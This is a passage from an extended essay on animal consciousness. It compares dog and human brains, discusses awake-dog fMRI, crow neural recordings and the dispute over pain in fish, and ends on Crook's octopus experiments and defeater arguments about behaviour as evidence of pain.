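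A test could reasonably use sight, since dogs in *Eyes or Nose* (2025) found food faster by sight than by smell, whichever sense they seemed to favour. But the experimenters could not reuse the timings from the human version. Dogs see fewer colours than people do and detect faster flicker, so a flash that a mask hides from a person might be visible to a dog. The experimenters would have to vary the length and contrast of the flash until they found a range in which the flash still drew the dog towards the wrong side.

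The dog could touch one of two panels with its nose and earn food for choosing the one opposite the cue. Nobody in the room should know the right answer, so that the dog can't pick it up from a person's behaviour. If the dog scored below chance with very brief cues and above chance with longer ones, the experimenters would look for the cue length at which its performance jumped. Then they would have to teach the same dogs several more tasks, such as waiting out a gap between cue and food or reversing a rule, and see whether the jump came at the same length each time. This would take a long time, since two crows in a comparable experiment needed 26,000 and 41,000 training trials. Long drilling can also turn a flexible choice into a habit, and a dog might fail only because it was bored.

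A dog that passed would give better evidence of visual experience than any experiment has so far. Pain would be harder to test this way. Researchers would first have to find abilities that people have when an injury hurts but lose when an equally bad injury doesn't, and then hurt dogs to look for the same difference. The imagined dog would pass every version of the test, as it would any test of behaviour.

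## How a dog's brain compares with a human one

If the argument from ancestry is right, the parts of a dog's brain involved in pain should resemble those in a human brain. Anatomists have been comparing the parts of the two brains for well over a century. Finding out how the parts work is harder, and researchers began scanning the brains of awake dogs only around 2012.

### What the two brains share

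The brainstem, at the top of the spinal cord, contains groups of cells that keep an animal awake, and damage to them can put a person into a coma. Above it is the thalamus, which passes on signals from all the senses except smell to the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. In both species, most of the cortex has six layers of cells, and the cortex sends fibres back to the thalamus. *A diffusion tensor imaging white matter atlas of the domestic canine brain* traces the dog's fibres between the thalamus and the frontal, parietal and occipital parts of the cortex. Dogs and people both alternate between deep slow-wave sleep and REM sleep, when people have most of their vivid dreams. The same general anaesthetics work on dogs and people.

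The pathways for pain also look alike. Signals of damage travel from the paw up the spinal cord to the thalamus and on to several areas of cortex. In people, activity in the somatosensory cortex reflects where an injury is and how strong the sensation is, while activity in the cingulate and insular cortex more closely reflects how unpleasant it is. Dogs have all of these areas. Guran, Boch and colleagues (2024), in *Functional mapping of the somatosensory cortex using noninvasive fMRI and touch*, ran a backscratcher down the flanks of 22 awake dogs in a scanner. The somatosensory cortex responded, mainly on the side opposite the touch, as in people. Part of the cingulate cortex also responded, which may have been related to whether the dogs liked being touched or to controlling their movements. The touch was harmless, so this is only indirect evidence about pain.

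Boch, Huber and Lamm (2024), in *Domestic dogs as a comparative model for social neuroscience*, accept that dogs and humans inherited their primary sensory areas, where signals from the eyes, ears and skin first reach the cortex, from a common ancestor. They warn against assuming the same about the rest of the cortex. They describe the ancestor's brain as smooth, with a small six-layered cortex made up mainly of sensory areas. Most of the cortex that people associate with thinking expanded separately in the two lineages after they split.

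### Where they differ

The temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, is an example of this separate expansion. In people a deep groove marks its upper border, but in dogs a similar-looking groove runs through its middle. The lobe processes sights and sounds in both species, but the two lineages seem to have evolved it independently, so a matching position doesn't prove homology. Humans also have much larger frontal and parietal lobes in proportion to the rest of the cortex, while in dogs the temporal and occipital lobes have expanded more.

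The contrast is greatest in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, which people use for planning and holding things in mind. Early in the twentieth century, the German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann measured its share of the cortical surface. The review *The prefrontal cortex* gives his figures as 29 per cent for humans, 17 per cent for chimpanzees and 11.5 per cent for rhesus monkeys. His figure for dogs was about 7 per cent. Such estimates depend on where anatomists draw the border. *The prefrontal cortex* puts only 8 per cent of human cortical neurons in the region, whereas the figures in *The uniqueness of the human brain* work out at about 29 per cent, partly because they include neighbouring areas that help to plan movements.

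Dogs have some frontal features of their own. Boch, Karadachka and colleagues (2026) compared the brain folds of 26 species in *Between-species variation in neocortical sulcal anatomy of the carnivoran brain*. They found an extra frontal groove in dogs, wolves and other highly social members of the dog family, but not in foxes, cats or bears. The groove may be related to living in packs, though nobody has shown what the surrounding cortex does.

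Dogs also have far fewer neurons than humans. For *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) dissolved half of each brain in detergent, counted the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid and doubled the result. They examined only two dogs, a golden retriever with about 625 million neurons in its cortex and a small mongrel with 429 million. A human cortex has about 16 billion by the same method, roughly 25 to 37 times as many. These counts seem unlikely to settle which animals feel pain. The retriever had nearly 50% more cortical neurons than the mongrel, and a brown bear had only 251 million, about the same as a cat, but nobody concludes that retrievers feel more pain than mongrels or that bears feel hardly any.

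A dog's brain has smell connections that anatomists have not found in people. A team at Cornell University scanned 23 healthy dogs and traced a bundle of fibres from the olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose, directly to the occipital lobe, which processes sight. The senior author, Pip Johnson, told the veterinary news site MRCVSonline that nobody had seen this connection before in any species, and compared the size of the dogs' smell tracts to that of the human visual system. The bundle may help dogs work out where a smell is coming from, though a map of fibres doesn't show what information they carry. *Dogs’ olfactory resting-state functional connectivity is modulated by age and brain shape* (2025) found that the links between smell areas in 33 pet dogs varied with age and brain shape.

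These differences probably affect what a dog's experience is like, particularly when it smells something. They are weaker evidence about whether a dog has any experience at all, because the largest differences are in smell and planning, and people who lose their sense of smell or plan badly still feel pain.

### Getting a dog to lie still

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds. It works only if the head hardly moves, and the scanner is cramped and about as loud as a lawnmower. Researchers used to anaesthetise dogs before scanning them, so they could not study the brain of an alert dog.

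Karl and colleagues trained 24 pet dogs to be scanned awake, using rewards and no restraint. The training had 17 steps in a wooden and plastic copy of a scanner and 12 in a real one. Each dog first learned to lie flat on the floor with its head in a copy of the coil, the part of the scanner that surrounds the head and picks up the signal. It then got used to a ramp, a moving table, earplugs and recordings of scanner noise, which the trainers made louder over several sessions. In the real scanner, the dogs got pieces of sausage during their first scans and later had to wait until the end. By then they could watch videos for up to seven minutes without moving, and they were free to leave whenever they liked.

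Berns, Brooks and Spivak (2012) published the first such scans in *Functional MRI in Awake Unrestrained Dogs*. They scanned a mongrel called Callie and a border collie called McKenzie. Each dog rested its chin on a moulded support while its handler gave one of two signals. A raised left hand meant the dog would get a piece of hot dog, and two hands pointing towards each other meant it would get nothing. The handler held the signal for about ten seconds, and the dog had to keep still throughout.

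The researchers looked mainly at the caudate, a structure deep in the brain that responds in people and monkeys when something signals a reward. In both dogs, the right caudate responded more to the signal for food. The statistical evidence was modest in each dog, and the team discarded about 40 per cent of the images, mostly because the dogs moved while eating. But the response appeared in the same place in both dogs, where the researchers expected it from earlier work on other species. Later studies by several laboratories have also found responses in the caudate in dogs other than Callie and McKenzie.

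### Voices, faces and the brain at rest

In 2014, Attila Andics and four colleagues in Budapest scanned 11 dogs and 22 people while they listened to human voices, dog sounds and other noises. Both dogs and people had areas of cortex that responded most to the voices of their own species. In both, an area near the primary auditory cortex responded more strongly to happier-sounding voices, whether they came from dogs or people. Two years later, the team played 13 dogs words of praise and neutral words in different tones of voice. The dogs' reward areas responded most to praise spoken in a praising tone. Huber and Lamm (2017), in *Understanding dog cognition by functional magnetic resonance imaging*, call these studies particularly exciting but warn that results from so few dogs are preliminary.

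Andics and his colleagues suggested that voice areas might be older than the split between dogs and humans. They may be right, but the temporal lobes evolved separately in the two lineages, so convergence is a serious alternative. If the voice areas are convergent, they don't support Sober's argument from common ancestry.

The evidence on faces is less consistent. People have patches of cortex that respond much more to faces than to other things. Cuaya, Hernández-Pérez and Concha (2016), in *Our Faces in the Dog's Brain*, scanned seven dogs and found that the temporal cortex responded more to human faces than to everyday objects. However, it could have been responding to living things in general rather than to faces specifically.

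In *Comparative Brain Imaging Reveals Analogous and Divergent Patterns*, Bunford, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues (2020) showed 20 dogs and 30 people short videos of faces and the backs of heads, both human and canine. The people had several brain areas that responded more to faces than to the backs of heads. The dogs had none, even when the researchers relaxed their statistical threshold, but they had areas that responded more to dogs than to people. The preference for their own species was stronger than any preference for faces in 94.6 per cent of the dogs' visually responsive cortex, compared with 10.8 per cent of the people's. *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog* also found face areas only in humans, but it found an area in dogs that responded especially to bodies.

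Dogs may therefore recognise one another using brain areas organised rather differently from ours. This difference matters little to whether a thorn hurts a dog. People with damage to the brain areas that process faces may fail to recognise their own family, but an injury hurts them as much as it hurts anyone else.

In *Dog brain representations of human facial expressions*, Hernández-Pérez, Concha and colleagues (2026) first showed eight dogs happy and neutral human faces. A region of the right temporal cortex, extending to the caudate, responded more to the happy ones. The team then showed 12 dogs new faces and trained a computer program to identify which expression a dog was looking at from activity in that region. The program distinguished happiness from sadness, anger or fear 61 to 70 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50. It could not distinguish the three negative expressions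 from each other, although patterns elsewhere in the brain distinguished fear from anger and from sadness. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues point out that words such as "happiness" describe the photographs, not what the dogs felt.

Researchers can also scan dogs at rest. When people rest, activity in certain areas at the front and back of the brain rises and falls together. Psychologists call these areas the default mode network, which is active when people daydream or think about themselves. Earlier studies had found that activity in the front and back areas did not rise and fall together in dogs. Szabó, Czeibert and colleagues (2019), in *Resting-state fMRI data of awake dogs (Canis familiaris)*, scanned 22 dogs for two six-minute periods and found several networks, including one that linked the front and back, much as in primates.

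Finding this network in dogs does not show that they were daydreaming, because researchers have found a similar one in anaesthetised monkeys, which were probably having no experience at all. fMRI is also least informative about the front of the brain, where dogs and people differ most, because the large air-filled spaces in a dog's nose distort the signal there. Szabó and colleagues rejected results from the worst-affected region.

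In 2024, Boch and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how dogs perceive people and other dogs. The median sample was 12 dogs. None of the teams had registered their plans in advance, and several did not report exactly where in the brain they found activity. Failing to find an area in so few dogs is weak evidence that it is missing, and a surprising area found only once may be due to chance.

### From a brain region to a feeling

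In a 2013 essay for the *New York Times*, Berns argued that the caudate results may be a sign that dogs have emotions. Many of the things that activate the caudate in people also give them pleasure, and these things activate it in dogs too. By that reasoning, Callie's scan may be a sign that she was enjoying the thought of a hot dog.

Neuroscientists call this a reverse inference because it reasons from activity in a brain region back to a mental state. The more selectively the region responds to that state, the stronger the inference. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caudate responded 90 per cent of the time when an animal enjoyed the prospect of food, and 80 per cent of the time when it predicted food without feeling anything. A response would then favour enjoyment by only 9 to 8. In fact, the caudate also helps to control movement and to learn which actions bring rewards. In 2012,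 Berns and colleagues themselves explained their result as a prediction of reward, which a simple computer program can make.

Callie's reward system responded to a hand signal, but even in people, a reward region can respond to a signal that the person doesn't consciously see. In 2008, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues showed people masked symbols that predicted whether a gamble would win or lose money. The players could not tell the symbols apart when asked, yet they learned to gamble more often after the winning ones, and activity in the ventral striatum, a reward region next to the caudate, tracked this learning. They did see how much they had won, so the study doesn't show that reward can occur without any experience. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has also argued from experiments on rats that wanting a reward and liking it depend on partly different mechanisms. The caudate's response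 to a signal for food would fit wanting at least as well as liking.

In *Functional MRI of the Olfactory System in Conscious Dogs*, Jia, Pustovyy and colleagues (2014) delivered odours to six Labradors, both awake and under light anaesthesia. The olfactory bulb and the neighbouring smell cortex responded in both conditions, while the frontal cortex responded mainly when the dogs were awake. Activity in a dog's smell cortex is therefore poor evidence that the dog is consciously smelling anything. The frontal difference is more interesting, because anaesthetised people also keep some sensory responses while activity elsewhere in the cortex falls. But this difference might also arise because the anaesthetised dogs could not sniff, or because the drugs alter blood flow, which is what fMRI measures.

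Behaviour can make a reverse inference safer by narrowing down what the brain activity does. Huber and Lamm think reverse inference is a bigger problem in dogs than in people because a dog that must lie still in the scanner can do little to show what is on its mind. Some researchers have instead tested dogs outside the scanner. In one experiment that Boch and colleagues review, the difference between a dog's caudate response to praise and its response to food predicted whether it would later choose its owner or a bowl of food. This is good evidence that the caudate registers how much a dog values something, but it concerns only the role that pleasure plays, not whether the dog feels it.

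The owner already had a reason to think that dogs enjoy food, but it assumed that a dog's eagerness and a person's come from the same sort of process. The caudate result supports that assumption, because the caudate is much older than the split between dogs and humans and does similar work in both. The scan alone still could not show that Callie felt pleasure.

### Dogs without a cortex

Nineteenth-century physiologists studied the brain by removing parts of it. In 1892, Friedrich Goltz of Strasbourg described three dogs from which he had cut away nearly all the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that includes the cortex. One of them lived for 18 months. It slept and woke, walked about, and grew restless when it had not eaten. It ate meat held to its muzzle but spat out meat soaked in bitter quinine. When somebody pinched its skin, it growled and snapped.

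The dog no longer recognised people or other dogs, could not find food for itself and showed no sign of pleasure, however kindly its keepers treated it. The operation had damaged structures beneath the cortex and left a few scraps of cortex behind, so Goltz could not be sure which losses came from the missing cortex.

Dogs can learn new associations without a cortex, although Ivan Pavlov thought they couldn't. In 1934, Elmer Culler and Fred Mettler repeatedly sounded a signal before giving an electric shock to a dog without a cortex, and the dog came to react to the signal. It struggled with its whole body, whereas a normal dog learns to lift only the paw about to be shocked. In 1948, R. B. Bromiley reported that a dog without the six-layered cortex had learned the more precise response of lifting its leg.

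Most owners would take growling and snapping at a pinch as signs of pain. Goltz's dog did both with almost no cortex, so either these behaviours can occur without pain or a dog can feel pain without a cortex. The second possibility matters much more for birds and fish. Either way, an owner can't treat a growl as a sign that the dog's cortex is doing what a human cortex does during pain. The simple learning in the later experiments is also not evidence that a dog's cortex is working as a human's does.

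An ordinary dog may still feel something when it growls. A person's cry may also begin in the brainstem, and it usually comes with pain. But behaviour that Goltz's dog could not manage, such as picking out a familiar person and going to them for comfort, gives the owner better evidence than a growl does. It seems to need the cerebrum, so a dog that does it is more likely to be using the parts of the brain that people use when they are in pain.

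Goltz's dog is also the closest anyone has come to making the imagined dog, since it reacted to injury with much of the usual brain mechanism missing. But it was easy to tell from a normal dog. In dogs, at least, removing that much of the mechanism also removes much of the behaviour.

### How far the actual dog is from the imagined one

A real dog seems to be very different from the imagined one, because it has the same arousal systems as a human, the same loops between thalamus and cortex, and the same general pathways for pain and reward. The evidence for this similarity is strongest for the older parts of the brain, which both species inherited, and weaker for the newer parts of the cortex, where similar functions may have evolved separately. Anatomy and the effects of drugs support the similarity better than fMRI does, because so few dogs have been scanned and none of these studies scanned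 a dog in pain.

Some findings would have counted heavily against this verdict. Anatomists might have found that signals of injury never reached a dog's thalamus or cortex, or that dogs had no cingulate or insular cortex. General anaesthetics might have left dogs awake, or morphine might have had no effect on their reactions to a wound. The caudate might have failed to respond to the signal for food while some structure not found in people responded to it. Any one of these findings would have suggested that dogs' familiar behaviour was produced by brain mechanisms unlike ours.

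Research on people could still change the verdict. If scientists found that an injury hurts only when the prefrontal cortex does something that a dog's much smaller one cannot do, the actual dog would be closer to the imagined dog than it now appears. Some evidence already counts against this, since people with extensive prefrontal damage still say that injuries hurt, although some seem to mind less.

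## Birds, fish and octopuses

Nobody has found the imagined dog, but many animals behave in familiar ways with brains far less like ours than a dog's. Crows use tools, injured trout lose their appetite, and an octopus with a wounded arm tends the wound. None of them behaves just like a dog, but they give researchers real cases to study.

### Forebrains without layers

All vertebrates have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, one region expanded into the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. Birds lack a neocortex because it evolved in the mammal lineage after mammals' ancestors had split from those of birds. Most of a bird's pallium consists instead of clusters of neurons, many of them in a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge.

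In the early twentieth century, anatomists took these clusters as a sign that birds act mainly on reflex. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), that view began to change in the 1960s, when Harvey Karten traced the connections inside the ridge and found circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded the opposite, because the ridge and the neocortex grow from different regions of the pallium.

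Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, one group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a second group combines them and a third sends the result out of the pallium. But the groups form in different places and in a different order. The receiving neurons are among the first to form in the chick's ridge, but in the mouse they form after other neurons. The excitatory neurons, which stimulate other neurons, use different sets of genes in chicks and mice, although the inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, are very similar. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits had evolved separately and converged.

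Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found much the same division. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, but many of their excitatory neurons have diverged. Some inheritance is still likely, since a third study found that chickens, mice and humans share stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop. The case for convergence also assumes that inherited circuits must develop in the same way, an assumption some biologists reject. Experts who spoke to Quanta Magazine disagreed about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth.

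If the circuits evolved separately, Sober's argument from common ancestry supports consciousness less strongly in a crow than in a dog. But birds and mammals would then have evolved similar wiring independently, and the neuroscientist Maria Tosches thinks there are only a limited number of ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain. If she is right, the imagined dog might be very hard to build, because anything that behaved just like a dog would tend to need circuits like a dog's. A bird's brain has similar wiring to a mammal's but different cells, so whether it counts as a deeply different mechanism depends on the level of description.

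### Two crows and a faint square

Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, looked for activity in a crow's brain that followed what the crow perceived rather than what was on the screen. They trained two carrion crows on a task in which each trial had four steps:

1. The crow faced a dark screen and kept its head still.
2. In half the trials, a grey square appeared for 0.3 seconds. In the other half, the screen stayed black.
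3. The screen was then black for 2.5 seconds.
4. A red or blue square appeared. If it was red, the crow had to nod if there had been a grey square and keep still if there hadn't. If it was blue, the crow had to do the opposite.

The crow could not prepare its response during the 2.5 seconds because it did not yet know which colour was coming. So any brain activity in that time that distinguished "yes, there was a square" from "no, there wasn't" could not simply be preparation to nod.

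The experimenters also varied the brightness of the grey square. The crows almost always detected the brightest squares, but answered "yes" to the faintest only about half the time. A cell that follows the crow's perception should respond differently to equally faint squares depending on whether the crow then answers "yes" or "no", while a cell that only registers light should respond the same way in either case.

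The team recorded 480 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area that serves many of the functions in birds that the prefrontal cortex serves in mammals. Wagener and Nieder later reanalysed the recordings in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*. They found that 262 of the neurons responded differently to a bright square and an empty screen, 165 of them during the wait. When the square was faint, the activity of 47 of those 165 varied with the crow's later answer. Activity soon after the square appeared mostly reflected its brightness, while later activity predicted the answer.

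The connection was fairly loose for any one cell. Guessing would distinguish a "yes" trial from a "no" trial 50 per cent of the time. Someone who knew only how fast a typical cell of this kind had fired in each could do so about 65 per cent of the time when both trials had faint squares, but only about 55 per cent of the time when neither had a square and the crow had wrongly answered "yes" in one of them.

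The University of Tübingen's *Tübingen researchers show conscious processes in birds’ brains for the first time* (2020) reported that the cells stayed silent when the crows perceived nothing. The second analysis corrected this by showing that 28 of the 47 cells fired more for "no" than for "yes". This may be a result of the training, which made an empty screen as important to the crows as a square.

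Nieder and his colleagues called the activity a marker of consciousness in birds, and inferred that consciousness does not necessarily require a cerebral cortex. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün accepted the first claim in *The conscious crow* (2021). Global workspace theory predicts a local response to a stimulus, then a broadcast to the rest of the brain, and the crows' cells seemed to fit this pattern. The area where Nieder's team recorded is also the largest hub in the bird forebrain's network, so it is a reasonable place to look for a workspace. But Güntürkün did not think the experiment completely ruled out the cortex as the source of consciousness, because another team had just found layers and columns similar to those of a mammal's cortex in the sensory areas of the bird forebrain.

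Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, add that the recordings do not clearly favour any one theory. A recurrent processing theorist could accept the recordings and look for experience in the feedback loops of the crow's visual areas. Those areas have the cortex-like layers, but the area whose activity matched the crows' answers does not. So the experiment counts against the need for a layered cortex only if experience depends on activity in the area without layers.

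### A decision or an experience?

Gutfreund accepts the recordings but thinks they show how a crow makes a perceptual decision, which it might do without feeling anything. Whenever an animal responds differently to the same faint signal, something in its brain must differ. Researchers had already found such differences in other species without claiming to have found consciousness. If such a difference were enough to show consciousness, he argues, all active organisms would count as conscious, since they all make choices from uncertain information. He adds that Nieder's team admitted it was unclear whether crows have phenomenal consciousness.

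Crump and Birch suggest that the cells might instead have marked the square as unexpected, held it in working memory or registered that the crow should depart from its usual response. They also doubt that the crow's nod is a report of experience. An unseen square might influence a crow the way a masked stop signal influences people, especially after tens of thousands of practice trials.

The 2.5-second wait is some evidence that the crows were aware, because people seem to need awareness to link events across a gap like that. Crump and Birch would find the result more convincing if the crows also had to combine several features of an object, or recognise by one sense what they had learned by another. Bumblebees did the latter in a 2020 experiment. They learned by sight alone whether a sphere or a cube brought a reward, and then spent more time on the rewarded shape in the dark.

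If crows passed such tests, however, their flexible behaviour would be the evidence of consciousness. The recordings could help locate the process responsible, but Crump and Birch think the recordings would add nothing to the basic case that crows see consciously.

### Key's case against pain in fish

The fiercest dispute about pain in animals with brains very unlike ours concerns fish. The neuroscientist Brian Key has argued that fish feel no pain, most fully in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2014). He thinks pain requires certain kinds of circuit, which he finds in the human cortex and not in fish. His critics often sum up his view as "no neocortex, no pain", but he accepts that birds as well as mammals have the brain architecture needed for experience, so he cannot mean that pain requires a mammal's neocortex specifically.

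In *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), Key starts from the principle that structure determines function. For example, from fish to humans, smell depends on the same structures in the olfactory bulbs, and movement on the same kind of circuits in the spinal cord. He lists the main features of the cells, circuits and connections in the part of the human brain that he thinks is responsible for feeling pain, and concludes that fish lack these features.

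To explain why fish act as if they were in pain, he argues that much of their behaviour doesn't need the forebrain. Goldfish still escape from an electric shock after surgeons have removed their whole forebrain, and fish without a forebrain flee a net as nimbly as other fish do. They can often learn to avoid a shock when a light comes on before it, although they learn more slowly. Similarly, people whose spinal cords are completely severed pull a foot away from something harmful that they cannot feel.

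Key is also unconvinced by evidence that morphine calms injured fish, because the drug acts on the spinal cord and brainstem as well as the forebrain. He contrasts this with an experiment in which morphine made intact rats lick a paw injected with an irritant less. Rats with disconnected forebrains also licked the paw, but morphine did not reduce their licking, which suggests to Key that in intact rats the drug was acting on a feeling in the forebrain. He also expects an animal in pain to protect its injury, and points out that fish with amputated tail fins keep swimming against a current.

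Some of this evidence is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Key's. If fish can escape without a forebrain, escaping is poor evidence of pain. This does not show that an intact fish feels nothing when it escapes, just as Goltz's growling dog did not show that ordinary dogs growl without pain. The tail-fin example is less persuasive, because a fish in a current has little choice about swimming.

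Key's paper drew about 40 commentaries. Striedter (2016), in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, was amazed that scientists could reach such opposite conclusions from essentially the same data, and suspected that some had strong beliefs beforehand. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker called Key's focus on the cortex premature. Derbyshire (2016), in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, partly agreed with Key but allowed that circuits below the cortex might support an immediate, raw kind of pain. He considered the cortex clearly necessary only for pain that a creature explicitly knows it is in. An owner worried about a dog's suffering would want to rule out the raw kind too.

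The larger difficulty is that Key's evidence about where pain arises comes mainly from humans and other mammals. To apply it to fish, he has to assume that pain depends on the same structures in them, but the philosopher Matthias Michel has argued that different mechanisms might produce it. Birds make the assumption look riskier, because a part of their forebrain that has no layers does work like that of the prefrontal cortex. Function therefore does not always follow structure as closely as it does in the spinal cord.

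### What injured fish do

The best behavioural evidence against Key comes from fish that did more than try to escape. In 2003, Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle injected bee venom or dilute acetic acid into the lips of rainbow trout. The fish rocked from side to side, and some rubbed their lips against the gravel. They took about three hours to start feeding again, compared with about 80 minutes for trout injected with salt water. Newby and Stevens tried the acid injections in 2008 but did not see the rocking or rubbing.

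Sneddon's team also put an unfamiliar object into the tank. Trout normally avoid such objects, but trout with acid in their lips avoided it much less, and morphine largely restored their caution. *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* (2026) counts such lapses of attention among the more remarkable evidence that fish feel pain. People in pain are also easily distracted, and a spinal reflex would not obviously make a fish ignore something it usually fears. But an injury could also distract a fish without being felt.

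Fish even seem to give up something they want in exchange for relief, which is harder to explain as a reflex. Sneddon reported that zebrafish preferred a tank with plants and gravel to a bare one, but that after an injection of acid they moved to the bare tank if it had a painkiller dissolved in the water.

*Fish can show emotional fever* (2015) reports that zebrafish confined briefly in a net later chose warmer water, which raised their body temperature by an estimated 2 to 4 degrees. Mammals and birds also warm up under stress, and some scientists had linked this response to consciousness. The response alone is weak evidence of consciousness, since a stressed person's temperature can rise without the person noticing.

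Key has asked his critics to trace the circuits behind each behaviour instead of relying on stories about why pain would be useful. This is reasonable, and it would help to know whether the trout's distraction or the zebrafish's choice needs the forebrain. But researchers could use the circuits to settle whether they produce pain only if they already knew which circuits can produce it.

### A workspace in a fish's brain

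A global workspace is defined by its function, which is to gather and broadcast information. In people, it depends on a network that includes frontal and parietal cortex. Fish have neither, but a workspace theorist need not side with Key, because another part of the brain could in principle do the same job. Oryan Zacks and Eva Jablonka therefore asked in 2023 which part of a fish's brain might do it.

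Zacks and Jablonka proposed that the workspace in fish is their counterpart of the hippocampus, the structure that mammals use to remember events. It lies in the upper, outer part of the fish's forebrain. Remembering an event requires connecting what happened with where and when, so an animal's memory system already brings together information from many sources. They suggested that this system was the workspace of early vertebrates. As Maldarelli and Güntürkün explain the proposal, areas such as the prefrontal cortex later took over as the hub in mammals, and the hippocampus continued to form memories.

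An earlier experiment fits the proposal. In 2004, Manuel Portavella and colleagues taught goldfish to avoid a shock that followed a light, then damaged this part of the forebrain. The fish forgot what they had learned if there had been a gap between the light and the shock, but not if the two had overlapped. Learning across a gap is one of the behavioural markers of consciousness, so damage to a workspace might well disrupt it. But damage to the hippocampus also disrupts such learning in mammals, and few people think the hippocampus is the workspace. An ordinary memory system would explain the goldfish result just as well.

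The proposal therefore answers one of Key's arguments without refuting his conclusion. A fish could have a workspace without a neocortex, and if global workspace theory is right, such a fish could be conscious. Someone who thinks experience depends on particular circuits in the sensory cortex would not be persuaded, because the fish would have a workspace but lack those circuits.

### Octopuses and relief

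The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm with a simple nervous system. Nearly everything complicated about an octopus's brain therefore evolved separately from ours. An octopus has around 500 million neurons, about as many as a dog has in its cortex, but roughly two thirds of them are in its arms. The brain forms a ring around the gullet. Each arm has its own nerve cord, and even a severed arm will pull away from a pinch, so jerking back an arm is very little evidence that an octopus feels pain.

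The neurobiologist Robyn Crook looked for behaviour that an arm could not produce by itself. In an experiment she published in 2021, octopuses first explored a tank with differently patterned chambers, and she noted which one each octopus preferred. She then injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of some of them and confined each to its preferred chamber. When they were free to choose again, they avoided that chamber, while octopuses injected with salt water did not.

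To test for relief, Crook next gave octopuses with the acid injury a local anaesthetic, lidocaine, and kept them in a chamber they had not liked at first. They later preferred that chamber. Lidocaine had no such effect on uninjured octopuses, so the drug was apparently not pleasant in itself. The injured octopuses also worked at the injection site with their beaks, and stopped after receiving lidocaine. Crook also recorded from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain. The acid caused activity lasting more than half an hour, and lidocaine silenced it.

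This is much better evidence of pain than a flinch. The octopuses associated a lasting state of one arm with the sight of a place, and that association later guided how they moved their whole bodies. They also valued the anaesthetic only when they had a wound. All of this fits the role of pain. But lidocaine blocks signals from the wound, so it would remove the state whether or not the state hurts, as carprofen would in a lame dog.

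Crump and Birch suggest strengthening the case with neural evidence, such as the octopus's unusually large vertical lobe, a brain area involved in learning and memory. The lobe is evidence that octopuses can learn in complex ways, but it is not an inherited counterpart of any human pain area. An owner who thinks a state hurts if it plays the role of pain has good reason to think that Crook's octopuses hurt. The reason is much weaker for an owner who relies on a shared process, though nobody can rule out that octopuses evolved the relevant process independently, because nobody knows exactly what it is.

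### Why brains and behaviour need each other

People who deny that fish are conscious mostly argue from brains, while those who believe fish are conscious mostly argue from behaviour. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022) observes that each side's assumptions limit what it can show. Crump and Birch reach a similar conclusion by comparing the crow experiment with the star task that Ben-Haim's team gave to monkeys. The brain recordings from crows are evidence of consciousness only if we assume that the crow's nod reports an experience, and the monkeys' behaviour is evidence only if we assume that their brains work enough like ours.

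Each kind of research could test the other's assumption. If masking experiments identified something that crows do only when they consciously perceive a square, researchers could record the brain activity behind it and compare it with activity in people. They might find that crows do it without broadcasting information across the brain, which would count against global workspace theory. If every species that passed such tests had some form of broadcasting, that would support the theory and give researchers a better idea of what to look for in a fish.

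One result could also undermine another. If an experiment showed that a crow nods correctly even when a mask hides the square, the cells that Nieder's team found would still predict the nod, but they would no longer be good evidence of experience.

In *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?* (2022), a collection of short essays, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme wonders whether his dog sees him when it looks him in the eyes. He thinks blindsight shows that behaviour alone can't settle this. In another essay, Marta Halina, David Harrison and Colin Klein argue that a list of behavioural markers needs support from mechanisms. Otherwise, researchers can't tell a real cluster of abilities from a "clutter" that merely happens to occur together in people.

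Crump and Birch imagine a case in which behavioural and brain evidence conflict. An animal responds differently to masked and visible cues across many tasks, just as people do. Researchers then discover that visible cues set off feedback loops in human brains, while signals in the animal's brain only travel forwards. The animal might perceive consciously without feedback, or it might have two kinds of unconscious processing that resemble conscious and unconscious perception in people. Crump and Birch think that the rest of the evidence might favour one of these explanations, but that the dispute would be hard to resolve.

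## Would a deeply different brain cancel the evidence of behaviour?

Suppose a vet examines the imagined dog's brain while the dog is licking its paw, and finds nothing like the process that goes with pain in people. Some other mechanism is producing the yelp and the limp. Until then the owner was almost sure the paw hurt, and now she has to decide how sure she should still be.

Mckilliam argues that the discovery takes away whatever support the behaviour gave her. He compares it to lending someone his car. The borrower sees that the fuel gauge is low and plans to stop for petrol, but then he tells her that the gauge has been stuck on empty for months. She now knows that the gauge is no guide to how much petrol is in the tank, which may still be empty. Philosophers call this information an undercutting defeater, because it shows that a piece of evidence is unreliable without supporting the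 opposite conclusion.

On his account, a limp is evidence of pain only because it is a sign of the process that people feel as pain. If something else causes a dog's limp, then the limp, like the reading on the stuck gauge, is not evidence.

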